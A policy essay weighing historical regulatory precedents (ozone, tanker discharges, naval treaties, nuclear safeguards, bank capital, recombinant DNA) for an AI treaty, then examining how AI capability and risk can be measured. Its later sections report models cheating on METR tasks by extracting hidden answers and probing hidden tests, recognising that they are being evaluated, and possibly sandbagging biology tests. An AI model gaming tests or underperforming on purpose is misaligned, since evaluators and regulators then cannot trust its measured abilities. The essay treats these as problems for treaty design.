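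Sabel and Victor deny that the Paris Agreement is experimentalist, despite its local pledges and regular reviews. They argue in Boston Review that its rules protect governments from the close scrutiny needed to learn from failure, and that it collects information by country when the useful lessons are about industries such as steel or cement. A reviewer may therefore learn that a country missed its pledge without learning which furnace failed. They still think the agreement is useful because it lets protesters and governments put pressure on polluters in its name.

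Neither climate treaty is therefore a fair test of the approach people associate with it. Kyoto had binding targets but no quick way to change them, no trade penalties and no American participation. Under Paris, countries repeatedly choose their own targets, but there is little of the intrusive comparison that experimentalists consider essential.

### Why ozone was easier

The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni thinks the difference has more to do with the industries than with the treaties. A few manufacturers made CFCs for a limited range of goods, she writes in Boston Review, whereas the whole world economy runs on fossil fuels. CFC production was worth about $2.2 billion in 1987. Oil and gas companies took in about $2.5 trillion in 2019, which is about 500 times as much after allowing for inflation.

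Sabel and Victor mention only in brackets that DuPont's alternatives might prove more profitable than CFCs. Battistoni calls this "the real story." An oil company can't drop oil as DuPont dropped CFCs, because oil is nearly all it sells. She notes that the fossil fuel industry paid for climate denial and lobbied against global agreements, and she doubts that better committees would make it cooperate. She thinks governments should instead build public support through investment, such as by buying out struggling shale oil companies and finding green jobs for their workers.

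Her objection is persuasive about oil, but it explains less of the ozone case than she suggests. A substitute that costs more to make can be profitable once the law takes the cheaper product off the market, so DuPont's interest in alternatives could have depended partly on its expectation of a treaty. Dugoua's figures offer some support for this, since they suggest that most research on substitutes came after the signing.

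The same doubt applies to the claim that states agreed because compliance was cheap. Dugoua notes that game theorists predict countries will sign an environmental treaty mainly when it costs them little. But her paper *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* describes, according to a summary, a series of agreements in which each round of innovation lowered the cost of the next agreement. If so, compliance was cheap partly because of the treaty. The first step still had to be cheap enough for governments to take, and the existing aerosol bans suggest that it was.

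Trade measures are the easiest explanation to exaggerate. The 1987 Montreal Protocol included them, yet hardly any developing countries had ratified it two years later. This doesn't prove that the threat was empty, because the import ban was just about to begin. But the parties created the Multilateral Fund the following year, and after that developing countries had both a penalty for staying out and a payment for joining, so the record isn't enough to separate the effects of the two.

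Montreal and Kyoto differ in all these respects, and with only two treaties to compare, nobody can say with confidence which difference mattered most. Battistoni's explanation and Sabel and Victor's could both be correct. A small industry with alternatives may have made agreement possible, and revisable rules with sector committees may then have strengthened an initially weak agreement.

### How far frontier AI resembles CFCs

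Few companies produce frontier AI, just as few produced CFCs, so governments could negotiate with all of them together. Like DuPont, Google earns most of its money from other products. But Google may well think it needs AI to keep its advertising business, whereas DuPont could sell its other chemicals without CFCs.

The concentrated supply of chips is another advantage, possibly a greater one than ozone negotiators had. A few companies design the processors that train frontier models, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them. Governments could count chips much as they counted CFCs, by adding production to imports and subtracting exports. The comparison is weaker after the sale, because a chip, unlike the CFC in a can of hairspray, can be used for years and switched from forecasting the weather to training a hacking model.

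The dangerous capabilities of frontier AI have no evident substitute. Hairspray manufacturers could replace CFCs without losing customers, because buyers did not care which gas the can used. But customers who pay for a model that finds software flaws want the same ability that worries governments, so the nearest thing to a substitute is to restrict who may use it.

In expected profits, AI is much closer to oil than to CFCs. Investors have paid for data centres in the hope of returns far larger than those from CFCs, and a strict limit on training would threaten those returns before they arrive. AI companies therefore have the money and the motive to resist, as Battistoni says of the oil industry. Their interests are less clear than an oil company's, though, because a rule that restrains all of them equally might still leave each with a profitable product.

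Some rules would be cheap to comply with and others very expensive. Testing a model before release costs little compared with training it. A ban on training more powerful models would mean giving up whatever those models might have earned or discovered, and nobody knows how much that is. The Multilateral Fund would therefore be difficult to copy, because it could look at the bill for converting a refrigerator factory, and there is no similar bill for not building a model.

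How closely AI resembles ozone on trade depends largely on the United States. It was home to the largest CFC manufacturer and was among the governments that pushed for the ozone treaty, so it could offer or refuse access to a market that other countries wanted. It is now home to most of the leading AI developers. If it wanted an AI treaty, it could use the same kind of pressure, strengthened by its control over chip designs. Without American support, other countries could close only their own markets.

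Negotiators who wanted to follow Montreal's order would also need an equivalent of the spray can, a use of AI that countries could give up at little cost before tackling the harder ones. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, one of the examples in the red lines campaign, might qualify, because no company earns much from that use. However, such a ban would not change how frontier models are trained or released, whereas giving up spray cans was enough for some countries to meet their first targets for CFCs.

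## What shipping, arms, banking and genetic-engineering rules show

The ozone treaty limited something that governments could count, but regulators have seldom had such an easy task. Those who regulated oil from tankers, warships, nuclear material, bank capital and gene splicing also had to choose early what to limit, and they often chose something they could observe rather than the thing that worried them.

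### Oil over the side

Until the 1950s, a tanker that had delivered its oil filled some of its empty cargo tanks with seawater as ballast and washed out the others. The oil left in the tanks mixed with the water, and the captain pumped the mixture into the sea before reaching port. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) puts the loss at 0.4% of the cargo, which was 400 tons per voyage for an average tanker and a million tons or more a year for all tankers.

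Governments first tried to limit where tankers could discharge oil. Szepes recounts in *MARPOL 73/78* that a 1954 convention banned tankers from releasing oily waste within 50 nautical miles of a coast but left them largely free to do so elsewhere. The convention relied on a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, to prosecute offenders. Many owners register their ships wherever it is cheapest, sometimes in a country the ship will never visit, and a government that earns fees from foreign-owned ships has little reason to fine them.

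MARPOL, the treaty that replaced the convention in 1983, also limits discharges. Near coasts, a tanker may release only water that leaves no visible trace of oil. Farther out, it may release up to 60 litres of oil per mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity per ballast voyage. For a ship that carries 100,000 tons, that is less than 7 tons of oil per voyage instead of 400. Mitchell thinks the per-voyage limit would have ended almost all oil pollution from tankers if captains had kept to it.

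But an oil slick doesn't show which ship left it. Aircraft and patrol boats had to catch a ship discharging oil, and if it was outside the coastal zone, its flag state decided whether to prosecute. Inspectors in oil-exporting countries could enforce the 1/15,000 limit more easily, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its residue. But those countries had little reason to inspect tanks, since they wanted the ship to load and the oil was on other countries' beaches.

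MARPOL also requires equipment on large tankers. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil, and crude oil washing systems clean the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Tankers built before 1980 need one of the two, those built between 1980 and 1982 need segregated ballast tanks, and later ones need both. An inspector in any port can check whether a ship has the required equipment, and the country that finds a violation can detain the ship.

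*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) compares two kinds of shipping rule, discharge limits and equipment standards. Both covered the same countries over the same period, and shipowners had strong financial reasons to break both, but the equipment standards produced "dramatically higher levels of compliance." Mitchell's book on the subject calls discharge limits "a failed strategy" and equipment standards "a successful strategy."

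The equipment rule was also more expensive. Separate tanks added $5 million to a tanker's price and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, whereas careful handling of the residue could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Part of the explanation may be that independent tanker owners didn't own the oil. Mitchell notes that the oil companies, which did own it, were especially keen on the 1/15,000 limit.

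The enforcement figures that Szepes collects suggest that captains had little to fear from breaking the discharge rules. A Dutch study of violations in the North Sea found that flag states properly investigated 17% of the cases reported to them, and that 6% ended in a conviction and a fine. A second study covered 1,335 violations that port states reported over seven years. The port states dealt with 238 themselves and passed 1,077 to flag states, which held some kind of hearing in about 5% of them. About one case, or just under 0.1%, led to any disciplinary action.

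Szepes credits MARPOL with reducing the oil that ships release into the sea from an estimated 2 million tons a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 450,000 tons by 2007. These totals include accidents and don't show how much each rule contributed. But a decline over twenty years fits the equipment rule, because new tankers replace old ones slowly.

The discharge limits set a goal and left the means open, as experimentalists prefer. The limits failed because hardly anyone could see what ships discharged. The rule that prescribed the means worked better, even though most shipping states thought it wasteful.

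Governments learned from the failure, but it took a powerful government to act on the lesson. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, describes how leadership passed from Britain, which had little evidence about what worked, to the United States, which had more power, cared more about pollution and could learn from over fifteen years of failed rules. The United States wanted double hulls, which were even more expensive than separate ballast tanks, and the other countries accepted the tanks largely to avoid double hulls. The American proposal worked much like a penalty default. Double hulls later became law anyway, and the University of Oregon's treaty database records a requirement for them on new tankers of 5,000 tons and above ordered after 6 July 1993.

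### Battleships counted, cruisers uncounted

The victors of the First World War were still racing to build warships four years after it ended. Leicht, who rejects AI treaties made in advance, argues that the race stopped only when political incentives changed, because Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty also defined how to weigh a ship, with its crew and ammunition aboard but without its fuel, so that all five countries would count tonnage in the same way.

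These limits worked for more than a decade. The powers scrapped old battleships, abandoned many unfinished ones and built very few new ones. The treaty did not provide for inspections, but battleships took years to build, in yards that foreign naval attachés could watch, so building a secret fleet was hardly possible.

The Washington treaty let a navy build as many cruisers as it liked, provided that none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. Britain had wanted to keep its newest cruisers, which were just under that weight. All five navies were soon building cruisers close to the maximum. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit on the total. The London treaty of 1930 set one for the United States, Britain and Japan, along with limits on destroyers and submarines. Four years later Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired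 at the end of 1936.

Several of Japan's cruisers were well over the limit of 10,000 tons per ship. Foreign observers could count the cruisers but not weigh them, so this limit was easier to break than a limit on their number would have been.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is good evidence for agreeing on a fixed limit first. The parties didn't need trials to know that 525,000 tons of battleships was less than they would otherwise build, and the limit saved all of them money while it lasted. But the navies turned to other kinds of ships, and the parties took eight years to extend the limits to those. A limit on training compute could similarly push AI developers towards methods that don't count as training.

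### Eight kilograms of plutonium

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories. The promise contains no number, but inspectors need one to decide how closely to measure and how often to visit.

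Nuclear inspectors use the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The threshold is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A non-nuclear-weapon state that diverted 7 kilograms of plutonium for a weapon would still break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the threshold only defines how much inspectors must be able to detect.

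Critics have long called the significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kilograms, too high, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms. Lowering it would make the inspectors' job much harder. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors have to supplement these measurements with seals and cameras. The threshold has stayed the same for decades, even though changing it would not require a new treaty.

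Inspections in Iraq had a more serious gap. IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material that Iraq had declared and found it where it should be. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been running a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium, partly at a site the IAEA had been visiting. A lower threshold would not have revealed the programme, because nobody was measuring the undeclared material.

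The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. States that accept it declare much more, including their uranium mines, nuclear fuel research and manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples that reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. The protocol changed how inspectors work without changing the prohibition. An experimentalist could recognise most of this cycle, although the evidence of failure came from a war rather than from reviewers.

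*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an Iranian opposition group exposed another secret nuclear programme in 2002. The IAEA inspected and found that Iran had broken its obligations, but it could only report this to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. A 2015 deal lifted sanctions in return for restrictions on Iran's programme and extensive monitoring. According to IAEA reports, Iran was complying with the deal when the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran reduced its compliance after American sanctions intensified. Leicht still rates the deal far above many other efforts against proliferation, because it was narrow and included China and Russia.

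The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal process for verification, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite it until defectors revealed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposed method of verification, partly to protect companies' proprietary information. Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would probably need effective verification, though their cases also show that governments resist verification that exposes valuable secrets.

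### Eight percent of what a bank owns

Bank capital, which is mainly money from shareholders and profits the bank has kept, absorbs losses before depositors are affected. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators from twelve rich countries, agreed that internationally active banks should have capital equal to at least 8% of their assets by the end of 1992. The committee has no legal power, so each country had to write the rule into its own regulations. The regulators chose 8% as a compromise, and nobody had calculated that it would prevent a crisis.

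The committee weighted assets by risk. A loan to an ordinary company counted in full, a residential mortgage at 50%, a loan to another bank in a rich country at 20%, and a loan to a rich country's government at zero. With $8 million of capital, a bank could therefore lend $100 million to companies, $200 million to home buyers, $500 million to banks in rich countries, or any amount to those countries' governments.

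A bank that wanted to grow without raising more capital had a reason to favour assets with lower weights. The weights were also crude. A loan to a solid manufacturer required as much capital as a loan to a company close to bankruptcy but earned less interest, so banks sold many of their safer loans and kept riskier ones. A promise to lend later required no capital if it lasted a year or less, and banks began offering promises that lasted 364 days.

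The committee added a capital charge for trading risks in 1996. In 2004 it replaced the crude weights with finer ones and let large banks estimate many of the risks with their own models. This gave regulators more information but let banks influence how much capital they had to hold. In July 2007 Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, announced a higher dividend because the new method had reduced its capital requirement, and by September its depositors were queuing to withdraw their savings.

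After the financial crisis, the committee required banks to hold more and better capital. In 2010 it also added a simpler test as a backstop, under which a bank needs capital equal to 3% of its total exposures, whatever their risk. Regulators had started with a crude measure and spent sixteen years refining it, and this backstop was cruder than the original. In 2017 the committee limited how far banks could lower their requirements by using their own models, setting a floor at 72.5% of what the standard method would give.

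Banks mostly obeyed the 8% rule, and supervisors could check this from their accounts. But supervisors couldn't see the risk itself, so the rule relied on a visible measure of it, which banks then had an incentive to keep low. An AI developer whose sales depended on one published test would have the same incentive to train its models to pass that test. The case supports agreeing on a number early, because a dozen countries had a common minimum within a few years. It also suggests that negotiators should expect to revise the number as companies learn to work around it. A more sophisticated version may be easier to manipulate.

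### Spliced genes in weakened bacteria

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and insert it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

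They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary bench to a sealed laboratory with airlocks. Riskier experiments also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH banned a few kinds of experiment, such as inserting the genes for botulinum toxin.

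The rules allowed scientists to test whether the experiments were as dangerous as feared. In a sealed laboratory, researchers put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria, and then exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other work showed that the usual laboratory strain survived poorly in the human gut. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from them.

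Other countries wrote rules similar to the NIH's guidelines on genetic engineering, but there was never a treaty. A committee could inspect an airlock more easily than it could calculate the chance of an epidemic. The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants. Private companies did not have to comply, though many said they would.

Experimentalists can reasonably cite the genetic-engineering case, since scientists ran trials, compared the results and then changed the rules. But a pause and strict precautions came before the trials, and advocates of early limits want the same sequence when an error could be irreversible. This sequence was easy to accept because the pause was short and careful laboratories could soon return to most of the work.

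Nobody can tell from the absence of an epidemic whether the precautions prevented one or whether there was never much danger. The NIH could also relax its rules with confidence only because researchers could study the hazard in a sealed laboratory without releasing it. It is uncertain how well developers could contain a frontier model during such a test, especially if the feared ability is breaking out of computer systems.

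### Weighing the five cases

| Case | Fixed first | Left to experience | What others could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker oil | Limits on discharges | Which kind of rule would work | Equipment, but rarely discharges | Much better compliance with the equipment rule |
| Warships | Total tonnage of battleships | Cruisers and smaller ships | Number of ships, but not always their weight | Few new battleships, many cruisers, collapse in the 1930s |
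| Nuclear material | A ban on new nuclear-armed states | Methods of inspection | Declared material | Iraq's secret programme, then wider inspections |
| Bank capital | An 8% ratio | Risk weights | Capital, but not true risk | High compliance, workarounds, repeated revisions |
| Recombinant DNA | A pause, then strict containment | How dangerous each experiment was | Laboratories and procedures | Rules relaxed within a few years, no treaty |

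The naval treaty is the clearest evidence for setting a number first, and the Basel ratio is considerably weaker evidence. Asilomar is the closest example of learning first. The tanker and nuclear cases mix the two, because governments made a binding commitment early and then learned, slowly and through failure, how to make it work. None of the five cases shows regulators experimenting for years without any limit in place and then writing a successful treaty.

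Ease of checking seems to have shaped the rules more than either theory would predict. Regulators repeatedly chose things that an outsider could count or inspect, such as ballast tanks, battleships, kilograms and airlocks. This made the rules easier to enforce but didn't ensure that they targeted the right thing. The Basel risk weights, for example, were easy to inspect but measured risk poorly.

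The tanker case is the best evidence on this point because both rules applied to the same industry. But the rules differed in more than visibility. An owner had to buy the equipment only once, while a captain had to choose to comply on every voyage, and a port could detain a badly equipped ship. Any of these three differences could have raised compliance with the equipment rule.

Comparisons between treaties are weaker still. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, warns that an agreement may perform well because its designers were skilful or because the problem was easy. The design also depends on the problem, since states may ban a harmful activity when they have an affordable alternative and only slow its growth when they don't. If bans then appear to work better than limits on growth, the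 reason may be that states used them on easier problems.

Choosing cases by their success makes this worse. Asilomar and the ozone treaty are attractive models because they turned out well, while few people study the agreements that governments never reached. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international monopoly. According to one analysis in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. That history is at least as relevant as the successes to a treaty that would freeze American AI developers' current lead.

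Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most stress how poorly the comparison fits. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but software is easy to copy and changes quickly. Private companies also do most AI development, and AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to persuade governments that the danger is real. Baker, among the more optimistic, argues that verification could be manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips.

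Hatz still defends the analogy, arguing that it supplies useful concepts, helps identify designs that are unlikely to work and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. Identifying such designs is probably the most valuable of these uses, because it can draw on the differences between the two technologies. Statesmen took international control of the atom seriously in 1946, but this shows only that such ideas can receive serious consideration. Hatz also notes that the method is limited because there was only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it with a different treaty.

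Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised*, looked at a wider range of institutions and worried about delay. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues think that a well-designed central body for AI could be useful, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than having many separate bodies. To protect against this, they suggest expiry dates and scheduled renegotiation. The naval powers had included a review conference in their treaty, but they had already built dozens of cruisers by the time they limited them.

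## Whether AI capability and risk can be measured well enough

The ozone negotiators could all measure CFCs in tonnes, and two inspectors who weighed the same drum would get the same answer. Manufacturers could hide CFCs from inspectors, but they couldn't change the weight of any that inspectors found. Chemists could also estimate how much ozone each tonne would destroy.

A good target for frontier AI would have to meet four conditions: states agree on what it means, testers get the same result twice, companies find it hard to game, and meeting it reduces harm. Training compute is fairly easy to define and measure consistently, but it is only loosely related to harm. Tests of what a model can do are more closely related to harm, but competent testers can get very different results from the same model. Nobody yet has a good way to measure the risk itself.

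### Counting operations

Developers can calculate training compute from the model's size and the amount of training text. For each word fragment in the text, training takes about two operations per adjustable value to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the error. These add up to the six in the earlier rule of thumb.

An inspector can check the number of operations a company reports against its hardware. Suppose the company ran 10,000 H100 chips for 100 days. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they averaged 40% of that speed. The total is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company reported a tenth of that, it probably left something out.

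The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law requiring frontier developers to disclose safety information and report serious incidents, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and counts any later training by the developer. The model in the example would fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones. The European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, but Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice because it gives regulators a definite cutoff.

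In both laws, crossing the threshold triggers duties such as testing and reporting, so the developer of a harmless model above it has to do some paperwork. The MIRI draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could build the harmless model. The same measurement error therefore does much more harm under a ban than under a reporting rule.

### What 10²⁶ will buy in three years

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, in three years. If it improves sixfold a year, the model will take about 4.6 × 10²³, which is below even the MIRI ceiling.

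The sixfold figure is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability scale. Among models that a company had built in the same way but with different amounts of compute, capability rose by an average of 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). Among the best models of each period, better methods added about 0.297 points a year at constant compute. A year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by *e*^(0.297/0.168), or nearly six.

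But their range runs from 1 to 50, so it covers everything from no erosion to the collapse of the threshold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10²⁴ operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | Never |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 years |

The range is so wide because Ho and colleagues had suitable data on only three model families, all Meta's LLaMA, with four models each. The estimated gains were about four- and fivefold for the two older families and about twentyfold for the newest. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the high figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

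A treaty could lower its threshold automatically to keep up with efficiency gains. But if negotiators divided it by three each year when the true gain was sixfold, after three years it would be eight times too high. If they divided it by six when the true gain was threefold, it would be eight times too low and would stop models that nobody had meant to restrict. The MIRI draft's limits on efficiency research would slow these gains, but they would also make the gains harder to measure.

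How the threshold should change also depends on its purpose. A threshold that marks a fixed level of danger has to fall as methods improve, but one that singles out the few most advanced developers has to rise, because more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations each year. Legislators who want one number for both purposes will soon have to choose between them.

### Compute that the threshold misses

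Training compute leaves out the computation done when people use a model. A model with a trillion adjustable values does about 2 × 10¹² operations for each word fragment it writes, so a long answer of 20,000 fragments takes 4 × 10¹⁶ operations. Asking for 1,000 such answers and keeping the best one takes 4 × 10¹⁹ operations and may solve a problem that the model usually gets wrong, with no change in its training compute.

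Caputo wrote in January 2025 that leading developers were already shifting from larger training runs to models that "reason" at length before they answer. He acknowledged disagreement about whether larger runs had stopped producing worthwhile improvements. His legal point holds either way, because the AI Act counts the compute that developers use for training, and regulators would have to interpret that wording very broadly to cover the compute used to produce each answer.

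Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, a method called distillation. Ho and colleagues left such models out of their efficiency estimates because compute used elsewhere can distort the figure for the final training run. An inspector would face the same problem and would need a rule for how much of the large model's compute to add to the small model's total.

For these reasons, compute is better for identifying which models to test than for deciding which are too dangerous to train. Advocates of a compute ceiling can still answer, correctly, that no other number is available before a model exists.

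### A forty-hour limit

A limit on capability needs a test, and one of the most widely cited is METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of software tasks and has models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the rate is 50%.

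Suppose a treaty prohibited the release of any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours, about a working week. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The model's measured time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

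| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given | Yes |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

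A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can write the software, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. But a treaty against hacking would be about exactly that kind of theft, so its drafters might want to count it as a success. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, though it looks like the neutral choice. Negotiators could put a scoring rule in a technical annex, which would settle whether OpenAI had broken the treaty but not whether the model was dangerous.

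Forty hours is also longer than any task in the test. METR (2026) noted in March that the test had only about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks often made the result uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. People had done only five of the 31 long tasks in the version introduced in January under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates (METR, 2026).

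A model's measured time horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at about 12 hours for 50% success but only about 70 minutes for 80%. A company deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised should use the 80% figure, while a government worried about attackers should use the 50% figure, because an attacker who fails can try again.

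### How fast the horizon grows

Negotiators who want a timetable need to know when models will reach the limit, as well as what the limit is. When METR adopted a new set of tasks, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over five doublings, that makes the expected date nearly six months earlier, although the models are the same.

Changing the definition of the time horizon has a larger effect. A forum post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, defines the horizon as the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. On that definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% measure over the same period.

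Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks get hardly any harder for models as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart does not mean that models have improved by the same amount each year.

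A treaty could require a pause if progress suddenly sped up, rather than when AI reached a fixed level of capability. Ho and colleagues tried to detect such a change with their capability scale. In simulations, their method usually spotted a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration, on average. On real data, it found that progress had become 1.95 times faster from April 2024. A treaty that required a pause when the pace doubled would not have been triggered, even though the measured increase fell short of doubling by far less than the likely error.

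METR also warns, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, against reading too much into any single horizon. By its account, an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do than to a day's work by an experienced employee. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cyber security, and are tidier than most jobs. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google used AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those on real work. These ratios are rough, because companies chose which data to release and Anthropic had released too little for Naam to use. But even a much smaller gap would matter if a treaty set its limit in hours.

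METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. Models continued to improve quickly on tasks where a program could check the answer, but they did worse on tasks that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A model could therefore exceed a 40-hour limit on checkable software work and still be poor at deciding what work to do.

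### Two scores on one day

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it instructions, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model achieved this with a specialised harness and scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one. The model would therefore have exceeded a treaty threshold of 80% with the specialised harness but not with the neutral one.

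The neutral harness is fairer for comparing companies, but a regulator who wants to know how much damage a model could do should use the best harness available, as a serious attacker would. If a treaty left the choice to developers, they would advertise the higher scores from the best harness and use the lower scores from the neutral one in their safety reports.

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results from a test much more relevant to the 2029 limit on models that can break into well-defended networks. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and had expected no model released that year to break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all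 11 of its completed attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

It still isn't clear whether the two successful models would break the 2029 limit. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave them more access to internal systems than the testers had intended, though no login details. They took over a hardened network without human help, but they didn't have to get in from outside. A real attacker would also have to deal with the safeguards on the public models and with security staff who fight back. Governments could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the models had broken into a well-defended network.

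The institute could at least be confident that the models had the ability it tested. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were only 78%, it would have had about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 attempts. Showing that a model can't do something is much harder. The strictest test any committee member proposed for the specimen clause on cyber attacks required no break-ins in 200 attempts. A model that breaks in on 1% of attempts would still have a 13% chance of passing. Testers would need about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. At $168 each, the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run, these would cost about $50,000, which any frontier developer can afford.

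### Models that notice the test

Running more attempts helps only if the model does its best. Models increasingly show signs of recognising that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

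Outside testers then disagreed about how much more capable the newer model was. On biology, Sequitur Research found large improvements over GPT-6 Astra, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. The blogger suspects that the model recognized that it was being tested and performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. But the testers may have asked about different things, and the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

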